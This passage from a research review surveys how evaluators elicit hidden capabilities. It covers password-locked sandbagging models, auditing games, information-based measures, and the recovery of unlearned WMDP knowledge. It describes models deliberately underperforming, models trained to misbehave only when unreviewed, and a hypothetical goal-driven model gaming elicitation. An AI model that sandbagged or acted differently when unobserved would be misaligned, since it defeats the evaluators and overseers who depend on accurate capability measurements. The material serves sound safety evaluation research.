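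Fine-tuning had the opposite pattern in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, where it needed the most examples for multiple-choice questions. An evaluator whose prompt works well on WMDP's multiple-choice questions therefore shouldn't assume that it will also bring out the model's full ability to write a long protocol or program.

Le and colleagues dispute the finding that steering fails on multiple-choice questions. Their method sets part of the model's activations to the value they take when it answers honestly, whereas earlier methods added a steering vector to the activations. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning. On models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. The earlier failure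 therefore seems to have come from the type of steering used.

It is less clear whether an evaluator could use the new version on an unfamiliar model. For most of their password-locked models, Le and colleagues took the honest activations from runs with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* points out that an evaluator who knows the password does not need elicitation. Le and colleagues reply that an honest prompt or a few honest examples can supply the same information, and that activations recorded on school science questions also helped recover withheld answers on WMDP. The evaluator still needs a situation in which the model is known not to be withholding answers.

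### Training also raised models that were hiding nothing

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which models were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of auditing games run by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators. One team prepared some models that underperformed without a password and others that did not, and another team, which did not know which were which, had to tell them apart.

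Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a test task from a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, restored every underperforming model to full performance on that task. But the same training also raised the scores of some honest models. One gained 10 percentage points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the auditors knew to be honest, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning questions.

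Some of the largest gains were in tic-tac-toe, where the training often brought models close to a perfect score. The computer opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves from the demonstration. An evaluator who looked only at the score could have mistaken one memorised game for a hidden skill.

A model known as Oak shows that training can also exaggerate a skill that really is hidden. Oak underperformed only on InterCode-CTF, the hacking benchmark from the previous section. The password raised its score by 13 percentage points, but in an analysis after the game, training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. By the usual formula, the training recovered roughly 270% of the gap. At least 22 of those points can't have come from undoing the lock, so the password score is a known reference point but not a true maximum. The extra points may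 reflect better use of the tools or something else that Oak's makers had never brought out, even with the password.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. This helps an evaluator who only wants to know how capable a model can become, because training raises the score whether the model was sandbagging or badly prompted. It doesn't help much with determining where the gain came from.

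The games also showed that training on one skill does not always unlock another. Another underperforming model, Cedar, did badly on a wide range of tasks, and training it on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak's lock covered only hacking, and training on other tasks did not unlock it. In Greenblatt and colleagues' work, unlocking spread despite separate passwords, so a lock that depends on the type of task may be more selective than one that depends on a phrase. If a model underperforms only in virology, for example, training it on a demonstration from ordinary chemistry may not restore the hidden skill.

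Both models also failed to improve when Taylor and colleagues trained them to stop refusing requests. A helpful-only baseline can therefore still miss a hidden skill, as Redwood Research warned. Some earlier studies did recover hidden skills by training away refusals, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training material much closer to the test. Such material could also raise the score of a model that isn't hiding anything.

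### Whether planted locks resemble natural failures

A lock that researchers add with brief fine-tuning may be easy to remove. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, found that their models lost the planted behaviour after further training, even on unrelated data, until the team took steps to protect it. Unrelated data can't have taught the missing skill, so if the skill returns after such training, that is excellent evidence that the model had it all along. It is poor evidence that the elicitation method is powerful, because almost any method would have worked.

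Greenblatt and colleagues saw a milder sign of the same effect. On two of their four tasks, a locked model scored slightly higher after fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's poor answers. They judge the increase too small to explain their main results.

They also tested the objection directly by training very small models from scratch with the lock already in place. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the task first and acquired the lock later, but the total was still small. This reply to the objection is reasonable but limited, because the models had 18 million parameters and the result may not hold for a large model whose weakness developed over months of pretraining.

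The researchers also replaced the password with a difference in the problem itself. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with a plainer notation, and it was as easy to unlock as the password-locked models. This looks more like a natural failure, since real models often do better in one language than in another. This test makes it less likely that the results depend on a literal password, although the researchers still deliberately trained the weakness into the model.

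Finke and colleagues responded to the problem by trying to make a hidden skill harder to elicit. They trained a Qwen model to find flaws in computer code but to report only those that a weaker overseer would probably have found too. Before that training, the model found about 71% of the hard flaws in the test set, compared with 8% for the overseer. To check that it still had the skill afterwards, the researchers looked for the correct flaw in its written reasoning, which the people trying to elicit the answer couldn't see. The model resisted prompting and training on unrelated data much better than earlier models, but the researchers rate it as only partly robust to training.

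How a model learned a hidden skill may affect how hard it is to elicit more than how strongly the skill was locked. Greenblatt and colleagues trained each password-locked model to give good answers whenever it saw the password, so it was well practised at giving them. A naturally latent skill might exist only as separate facts and habits that the model has never combined. The researchers accept that such a skill could take far more demonstrations to elicit, and they say their results are less informative about accidental elicitation failures than about deliberate sandbagging. This is a serious limitation for biology and chemistry, where low scores more often come from careless prompting and unfamiliar tasks than from sandbagging. Password-locked models may more closely resemble models that have been through unlearning, which sometimes hides knowledge without removing it.

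Even when researchers plant the underperformance themselves, a method that undoes one kind may fail on another. Le and colleagues found that underperformance caused by prompting, fine-tuning and RL each left a different pattern in the activations, and that steering based on one pattern did not transfer to the others. When they used RL to train a model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test, its accuracy fell from 85% to 4%, and steering recovered about 99% of the difference. But they had to measure the pattern afresh for that model, which researchers can't do in advance for a kind of failure they haven't seen.

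Taylor and colleagues add that a model with goals of its own might adapt to the elicitation by performing well on anything that looked like training and underperforming elsewhere, or by failing so consistently that RL had no successes to reward. They also see a possible advantage for evaluators, because such a model would have to work out when to underperform and might leave traces of this in its reasoning, whereas their locked models underperformed automatically.

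### Skills for which nobody can write a demonstration

The best results in all these experiments came from demonstrations whose quality roughly matched or exceeded the hidden skill. GPT-4 could write solutions for a 7-billion-parameter model, and Claude Opus could do the same for a modified Llama. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to write demonstrations, and if the model has also surpassed human experts, their answers will be weak demonstrations, like Llama 7B's. Even good answers from experts may not suit a reasoning model. Taylor and colleagues warn that training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt the style of reasoning such a model relies on.

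Greenblatt and colleagues' solution is to use RL, which requires a way to judge answers but not to write them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without any human labels matched or exceeded training with human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. If this held for hazardous subjects, evaluators would not need experts to supply the answers, but they would still need a trustworthy way to check what the model could do after training.

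That check is easy for a capture-the-flag task and much harder for a laboratory protocol. Taylor and colleagues suggest that when nobody can judge even the outcome, evaluators may have to train the model on tasks they can check and hope the effect carries over. They give Oak as an example of a model where it did not.

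## Measuring whether training unlocks a skill or teaches it

Evaluators of an ordinary model can't tell from its scores before and after fine-tuning whether the training unlocked a skill or taught it. With a password-locked model, the makers know that it had the skill before any elicitation.

Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to tell whether training unlocked a skill or taught it. Some count how many weights the training has to change, or measure how much information it adds to the model. Others check whether the untuned model ever succeeds given enough attempts.

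### How few weights have to change

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) takes the first approach. The researchers trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model's score and its score after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

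The share recovered follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grows. This pattern held across subjects, task formats, and several model sizes and families, including reasoning models, and when the models had more computation to spend on each answer. The researchers chose the parameters at random, and a better choice might need fewer, so their counts are upper limits on the minimum number needed.

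A parameter stored as a 32-bit number can hold at most 32 bits, so 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. Donoway and colleagues note that parameters rarely come close to this limit. Four hundred characters is enough for a short instruction but not for a school subject, so most of the recovered ability must already have been in the model. Training so few parameters is not very different from prompting. Redwood Research counts tuning a "soft prompt", a string of trained numbers that takes the place of written instructions, as a form of fine-tuning.

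The argument is weaker for the rest of the gap. Ten thousand parameters could hold up to 320,000 bits, or 40,000 characters, which is enough for a lot of facts, so some of what the larger runs recovered could be newly learned.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a similar method to look for hidden behaviours instead of hidden skills. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave, for example by leaving out an obvious safety warning, but only when the instructions at the start of the conversation implied that nobody would review the answers. Five control versions behaved well regardless of these instructions. Ten kinds of prompting attack did not distinguish the two groups, because they drew out the bad behaviour at about the same rate in both.

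The researchers then trained every model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, without the trigger, and updated only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour then showed it more strongly than its control did. When the researchers updated too few parameters, neither model learned anything, and when they updated too many, both learned the behaviour and the difference shrank or vanished.

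The method also worked on habits that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. A large automated search had found prompts that trigger this habit, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. For the larger models, Kane and colleagues trained only part of an adapter (a small set of extra parameters added to the frozen model). Training 5% of the adapter produced false claims at 64% of the level reached by training all of it. Angry outbursts and hard-drug recommendations stayed at 0%.

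One of Kane and colleagues' control tests shows the limits of using their method to measure skills. Google's Gemma3-27b-it needed only 5% of the adapter to start expressing emotional distress, which it was already prone to do in long conversations, but at least 25% to start answering English questions in modern Greek. The study looked at behaviours that a model is capable of but shows at different rates, and Gemma presumably did not learn Greek from a few hundred examples. If a handful of parameters is enough to bring out a skill, it was probably latent, but needing many is not good evidence that it was missing, because the model may have the skill and be disinclined to use it. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often their method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

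### How much information the training supplies

Donoway and colleagues measure the information directly, with a quantity called excess description length (EDL). They explain it with a story in which Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of training questions and their answers, called labels. Bob has only the questions. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers. Sending him billions of weights would take a lot of data, so she sends the labels and he does the training himself.

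Alice can do this in few bits because the model already makes predictions. If it gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send that label, which is also the usual measure of error in supervised fine-tuning. A label predicted with near certainty takes almost no bits, and the number rises as the probability falls. After each label, Alice and Bob train their copies of the model on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical. As the copies improve, later labels take fewer bits to send.

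The total cost is the sum of each label's loss before the model trains on it. The model doesn't absorb all of those bits in a useful form, because even after training it can't predict new labels perfectly. If the final model's average loss on unseen test questions is L, sending n new labels would still cost n × L bits. Subtracting this leaves the information that the model took from the training data and can use on new questions:

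EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first label before any training, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second label after training on the first, and so on. If the developer trains on the data several times, only the first pass counts towards the sum, because Bob has all the labels by the end of that pass. Later passes can still increase EDL by lowering the final test loss.

In a hypothetical example, two models train on ten questions and both finish with a test loss of 0.2 bits. The first model's losses are 2.0, then 1.0, then 0.2 for each of the remaining eight questions. They add up to 4.6 bits, and subtracting 10 × 0.2 gives an EDL of 2.6 bits. The second model's losses fall evenly from 2.0 to 0.2. They add up to 11.0 bits, so its EDL is 9.0 bits. The second model absorbed more than three times as much information to reach the same loss.

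If there is nothing to learn, EDL should be zero. Suppose we replace the answers to ten four-option questions with random letters. Each letter takes 2 bits to send, and a new random letter still takes 2 bits after training, so EDL is 20 − 20 = 0. The model may have memorised all ten letters, but that doesn't help it predict a new one.

A single EDL figure is hard to interpret because it depends on the training method. The learning rate sets the size of each correction to the weights, and Donoway and colleagues point out that making it ten times smaller slows the fall in loss and increases the sum. The two loss curves in the invented example could come from the same model, trained once at a sensible rate and once at one that was too low. An evaluator therefore has to keep the training method fixed and compare the result with those from tasks where it is already clear whether training unlocks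 the skill or teaches it. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't yet be used to measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning.

### What happens as the training set grows

Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes with the size of the training set. The invented example can illustrate this if we assume that each model stops training after two, five or ten questions, and that its test loss then equals the loss it would have had on the next question.

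| Questions trained on | First model: total EDL (bits) | First model: EDL per question | Second model: total EDL (bits) | Second model: EDL per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.30 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.26 | 9.0 | 0.90 |

The first model learned everything it needed from two questions, so adding the other eight only lowers its average gain per question. This decline is the expected sign of elicitation. The second model's average gain per question keeps rising as the set grows, which is a sign of teaching.

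One label can have such a large effect because it can settle which of several tasks the model should do. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can already produce all three, one labelled example is enough to train it to give the kind of answer the trainer wants on every later question. One demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model for the same reason.

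Teaching is slower because a new skill often has many parts. In a simple mathematical model, Donoway and colleagues suppose a task has K separate parts and each example shows one of them at random. Early examples teach parts that few test questions use, so the test loss stays high and the language model gains little per example. The gain per example grows as more parts become familiar, peaks at about 1.8 × K examples, and then falls because most new examples repeat parts the language model has already seen.

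The smallest training sets are the most informative, because the later decline in EDL per example can mislead evaluators. If a skill has 100 parts, EDL per example peaks at about 180 examples. Someone who compares training sets of 500 and 1,000 examples will see it fall and may conclude that the model already had the skill, when it learned the skill from the first few hundred examples.

The experiments broadly agree with the theory. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching does to reach comparable performance. In many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's best performance. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

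Donoway and colleagues describe companion experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and on TinyStories-1B. The amount of information absorbed per token fell steadily during elicitation but rose at first during teaching. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as it should.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that controlled what the model knew. Researchers first taught a model a related skill, multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier training cut that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the task, which had looked like teaching, now looked like elicitation. This evidence is much stronger than a correlation across existing models because the main difference was what the model had already learned.

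These experiments also link EDL to the number of trained parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and cheap form of fine-tuning, trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA fell well behind full fine-tuning once the information absorbed per adapter parameter passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. Donoway and colleagues think the difference reflects how little new structure elicitation requires storing, but they say no theory yet explains the exact values.

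### When a format looks like a skill

Learning the answer format can also produce a quick improvement. Suppose every training answer has the form "The answer is B". At first, the model's loss is 6 bits on the fixed words and 2 bits on the letter, since it is guessing among four options. After a dozen examples, the loss on the fixed words is zero, but the model is still guessing the letter. Its total loss has dropped from 8 bits to 2, and if the grader accepts only complete sentences, its score has risen from 0% to about 25%.

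An evaluator who looked only at the loss would see a large improvement from a few examples, as if training had revealed a hidden skill, even though the model had learned only a sentence. The reverse mistake is also possible because, in the theory, EDL per example can fall while the model finishes learning the format and rise later as the real skill develops. A study with a small training set may stop before the rise begins.

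Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the answer itself. They also suggest teaching the format beforehand, through clear instructions, a few worked examples in the prompt or separate training. Both remedies are harder to apply to a long answer such as a laboratory protocol, because its format can't be cleanly separated from its content. A model that learns to list quantities and controls has learned a format, but may also have learned something about doing experiments.

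### Whether the untuned model ever succeeds

Another check takes less compute because it requires no training. The evaluator gives the untuned model the same question many times, with some randomness in its word choices, and counts the successes. If the model succeeds once in 50 attempts, training that makes it succeed nine times out of ten has mostly made an existing ability reliable.

*TeachBench* (2026), a benchmark in which one language model tutors another, estimates the student's latent capability as the difference between its score with one attempt and its score with 64. The best tutor raised one-attempt accuracy by 7.63 percentage points. *TeachBench* concludes that tutoring mostly unlocks existing potential. However, the student's 64-attempt score was already near its maximum, so the test could hardly have detected tutoring that taught new skills.

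The check doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, because a model that knows nothing will almost certainly pick the right letter at least once in 64 guesses among four options. Questions with short numerical answers have a milder form of the same problem. The check works much better on capture-the-flag tasks, because a model is unlikely to produce the flag by luck.

A result of zero also doesn't show that training has nothing to build on. A model that fails 1,000 times in a row probably has a true success rate below 0.3%, but that could still be enough. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) gives some idea of the success rate RL needs. The researchers gave two models between zero and four examples of various physical mechanisms, then trained the models with RL. RL worked in all 22 cases where a model had seen examples and succeeded in at least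 2% of attempts before RL began. Success rates below 0.5% did not predict whether RL would work.

One mechanism, which concerns how radar measures velocity, seemed impossible for the model to learn, but it eventually did so without any examples. Its success rate was zero until the researchers gave it a general warm-up by training it on its own correct solutions. The rate then rose to between 0.2% and 1.1%, and the model went on to learn the mechanism through RL. These results call for caution because the researchers chose the 2% threshold after seeing the data, and the replication on the second model, Ministral 3 8B, missed the criterion they had set in advance.

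### What reinforcement learning can and can't add

The many-samples check is central to a dispute over whether RL gives models new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with many attempts. These results suggest that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and may narrow the range of problems it can solve.

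Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that such studies had stopped training too early. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Both findings can be right, since a short run on familiar mathematics may affect a model differently from a long run on varied puzzles.

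Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to explain when each result should occur. They borrow the mathematics of free energy from physics. Many RL methods reward good answers and also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. For a given question, the best possible compromise between the two is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

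where β sets the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the old probabilities and so can make a rare answer common, but an answer that started at zero stays at zero.

The effect can be sudden. Suppose a correct answer has an original probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, while wrong answers have a reward of 0. With β = 0.2, the correct answer's probability rises to about 13%. With β = 0.1, it rises to about 96%. That jump looks like a new ability, but it comes only from reweighting answers the model could already give. If the original probability had been one in a billion, training with β = 0.1 would raise it only to about one in 45,000.

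A language model gives almost every string of words at least a tiny probability, so testing whether an output has zero probability would be useless. Li and Liu instead ask what a model can produce with a realistic budget for sampling and search, and they call this its accessible support. Training that makes the model more reliable within that range is elicitation, and training that extends the range is what they call creation. Elicitation covers both answers that are common from the start and answers that appear only after many attempts, because in both cases scores improve by reweighting outputs the model could already produce.

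Answers that depend on a long series of unlikely steps are harder to reach, because the model rarely gets far enough to earn a reward. Li and Liu argue that training then needs something extra, such as a search that saves promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in outside information.

This account differs from the usual view that SFT imitates and RL discovers, because SFT can also expand what a model can do if a stronger model or a search program wrote the demonstrations. Li and Liu therefore say that a fair test of RL should compare it with SFT on successful answers selected by a checker, rather than SFT on ordinary demonstrations.

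The paper offers no experiments and no standard way to measure accessible support. Its formula also treats each question separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on easy problems can change how the model handles hard ones and help it solve some of them for the first time. This may explain why long RL runs achieve as much as they do, although *ProRL*'s results alone can't establish that.

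### Where the measures can disagree

The three measures can give different answers because they rest on different assumptions. The first two assume that using existing knowledge takes fewer changes, or less information, than storing new knowledge. The many-samples check assumes that a latent skill will occasionally appear without help.

The first two checks can give the wrong answer when the model lacks a single fact. Suppose a task depends on a five-digit number that the model has never seen. Learning it takes about 17 bits, which a few parameters could hold and one example could supply. This would count as elicitation if judged by size alone, even though the model has learned something new. The many-samples check would get this case right, because a model guessing at random would need about 100,000 attempts on average to hit the number. This matters in hazardous work, where someone who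 knows almost everything may still lack one crucial detail.

Long tasks cause the opposite problem. A model with an 80% chance of getting each of 30 steps right completes the whole task in about 0.12% of attempts, so 100 attempts would probably produce no success. If a little training raises the chance to 97% per step, the model finishes 40% of the time. Counting successes suggests that the training created a new ability, but measuring information might show that it only made the model more careful at things it could already do. Li and Liu would class such a task as lying at the edge of the model's reach. That description is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the model already had the skill.

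A password-locked model can also fail the many-samples check despite having the full skill, because it may imitate a much weaker model in every attempt. Repeated failure is therefore only weak evidence that the skill is missing, although repeated success without luck or outside help does show that the model had it.

### Using the measures on hazardous subjects

None of the studies reports using its measure on a test of hazardous biology, chemistry or hacking. The tasks in *Bits That Count* include arithmetic and science questions, and Kane and colleagues tested habits such as flattery and false claims about running code. The differences the studies found between elicitation and teaching may well carry over to hazardous domains, but the numerical thresholds might not.

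Small test sets make the EDL estimate imprecise. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on 57 of the 107 text-only questions in the Virology Capabilities Test and tests it on the other 50, and the loss varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The standard error of the estimate is then about 11 bits. Elicitation may involve only a few bits, so a single run couldn't distinguish it from a modest amount of teaching. More questions would help, but experts would have to write them, and a large training set on the most sensitive subjects would itself be a hazard.

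An average can hide an important gain on a small share of questions. Donoway and colleagues show that if a new rule saves 1 bit on 2% of questions, it improves the average by only 0.02 bits per question. A broad biology test could therefore show almost no new information even if the model had learned a rare and dangerous skill. The evaluator would have to measure that skill with a separate test.

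The three measures also require different kinds of access. The many-samples check requires only query access to a model that doesn't refuse and a trustworthy way to grade its answers. EDL requires reference answers and the model's exact probabilities for them throughout training, and the parameter method requires control over which weights change. Outside testers who work through a company's website can usually run only the many-samples check.

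An evaluator with fuller access could calibrate the measures on two models with known histories. One would have had a subject filtered out of its training data, and the other would have learned the subject and then gone through unlearning. Running the same training on both would show how many bits and parameters each case takes for that subject, which would give the evaluator a better basis than arithmetic for judging a new model.

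## Recovering knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove

Researchers know what a model knew before unlearning. If further training raises an unlearned model's score, either the knowledge was still in the weights or the new training taught it again. For isolated facts, a test can distinguish these two cases. It shows that several well-known unlearning methods left most of what the model had learned in pretraining still in its weights.

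### How unlearning lowered the WMDP scores

An unlearning method usually needs two collections of text, a forget set on the subject the developer wants to remove and a retain set on material the model should still handle well. A simple method trains the model normally on the retain set and reverses the training on the forget set, so that each update makes the forget set's text less probable.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a different method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), alongside the WMDP questions. RMU works on the model's activations instead of its answers. When the model reads hazardous text, training pushes the activations in one layer towards a large random vector, which the later layers can't make sense of. When it reads ordinary text, training keeps the activations close to those of the original model. RMU minimises

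total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

where the forget loss is the squared distance from the random vector and the retain loss is the squared distance from the original activations. A larger α protects general ability but weakens the forgetting. The forget set for biology was a collection of research papers on the same topics as the test, and the model never trained on the test questions themselves.

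The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The drop in knowledge is larger than the drop in accuracy because a model can guess some answers correctly. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, Yi-34B went from knowing about 67% of the biology answers to about 8%. Zephyr-7B had less cybersecurity knowledge to remove, since its 44.0% accuracy before unlearning corresponds to knowing only a quarter of the answers.

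RMU lowered each model's overall MMLU score by 1 to 2 points. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. They left its biology score between 43.8% and 59.5% and lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points, and two of them nearly destroyed its ability to hold a conversation.

RMU reduced accuracy on some MMLU subjects much more than the average suggests. Yi-34B's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 22.3% on virology and from 84.0% to 46.0% on computer security, subjects that medical students and network administrators need. Its accuracy on college biology fell by only about 5 points. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B, its score on jurisprudence, which they had wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. They did not try to remove knowledge of chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

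The forgetting extended beyond the published questions. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

Newer methods have improved on these figures. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes one that lowered WMDP accuracy further than RMU on two small models and kept slightly more of their MMLU accuracy. But a low WMDP score straight after unlearning doesn't show whether the method erased the knowledge or only hid it.

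### Attempts to get the knowledge back

Li and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was still there by training linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct answer from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information. This is weak evidence. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that a probe can miss information that is present in the weights, and RMU works by scrambling the activations that probes read. Li and colleagues also suspected that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers of the network.

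The researchers also tried an automated search for adversarial text, strings of odd words that make a model answer when it otherwise wouldn't. The search got the original Yi-34B to answer within 50 steps. The unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor. The test used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

Deeb and Roger cite a study in which hand-written prompts extracted hazardous information from RMU models that had withstood many automated attacks. They also cite work on a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books. Researchers recovered information from it in several ways, including by asking questions in a different format.

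Fine-tuning also recovered unlearned knowledge. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. They concluded that RMU does not protect models whose weights are public. They had designed it for hosted models, where the developer can apply unlearning just before deployment.

That experiment shows that fine-tuning can restore the knowledge in an open-weight model, but not whether the knowledge was still there after unlearning. The forget set contained the material that RMU was supposed to remove, so the model may have learned it again from that data.

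A common response is to retrain on too little material to teach the model much. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), by Łucki and colleagues, and a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues both measured accuracy after small amounts of retraining. Deeb and Roger cite Łucki and colleagues' results as evidence that unlearned models are vulnerable to attacks that should fail if the information were gone. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list Che and colleagues (2025) among the studies in which fine-tuning or other modifications brought out harmful behavior or capabilities in models that had seemed relatively safe.

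It is hard to decide how small a retraining run must be to show that the model still had the knowledge, rather than learning it again. If a model regains its score after 50 steps, nobody knows how many steps it would have needed to learn the subject from scratch. Some defences also slow all fine-tuning, so slow recovery doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

### A test that separates hidden facts from retaught ones

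Deeb and Roger start from a definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the training data would have contained the other date and pretraining would have produced slightly different weights. After complete unlearning, the weights should carry no trace of which date was true.

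Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover unlearned facts. They apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth.

The test depends on the facts being independent. For example, the collection includes the facts that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the video game Pac-Man came out in 1980, and nobody could work out the second date from the first. Suppose a model fails both questions after unlearning. If retraining it on the first fact also restores the second, the date of Pac-Man must still have been in the weights, and the retraining only undid whatever was stopping the model from using it. If the model recovers only the facts it was retrained on, the retraining probably taught it those facts.

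Fine-tuning on some of the unlearned facts can recover the others because unlearning treated them all the same way. A model that has learned to fail on a whole category can lose that behavior after fine-tuning on part of the category, much as the password-locked models regained general mathematical ability after a few demonstrations.

Deeb and Roger built three collections of facts that models learn in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into subjects that share little information, and a reduced version of WMDP. They cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 because some repeated the same fact and others tested a skill with a common template. In each run, they used 628 of these for retraining and the other 157 for testing. They did the unlearning on plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since a method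 that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

### How much came back

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, reversed training on the forget set, and training on sentences that stated wrong answers. The researchers limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on the material to be kept fell by no more than 5%. RMU and reversed training substantially lowered accuracy on the facts to be forgotten, while training on wrong answers lowered it less.

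After retraining, accuracy on the held-out facts returned close to its original level with all three methods and all three collections. Deeb and Roger report the result as a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88% in every case. Retraining both models in the same way is a sensible precaution because it cancels any improvement from practice with the question format.

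The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 53%. The recovery rate is 53/60, or 88%, but a model that only guessed would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. If we count only the points above chance, the unlearned model recovers (53 − 25)/(60 − 25), or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

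Weak unlearning doesn't explain these results. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material to be kept dropped to 25%, too low for the model to be useful. Retraining still restored a high score on the held-out dates. They also retrained the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

On models treated with RMU, automated prompting failed in one small test, skilled people writing prompts by hand succeeded at least some of the time, and retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. These studies used different models and questions, so they support ranking training above prompting but don't show how large the gap is. An evaluator who had tried only automated prompts could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

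An attacker who has the model's weights gains more from fine-tuning on part of the removed material than from ordinary relearning, because that part is enough to recover the rest.

### Whether the test could have given another answer

To check that their test would not find hidden knowledge where there was none, Deeb and Roger made up random names and birth years that no model could have seen. They retrained an ordinary model on four fifths of these and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, a few points above the 25% expected by chance, so training on some birthdays evidently does not teach the others. Some excess over 25% is unsurprising, because they picked the best of several training runs by its score on the held-out questions, and a score from two runs of 157 questions can be off by about 5 points.

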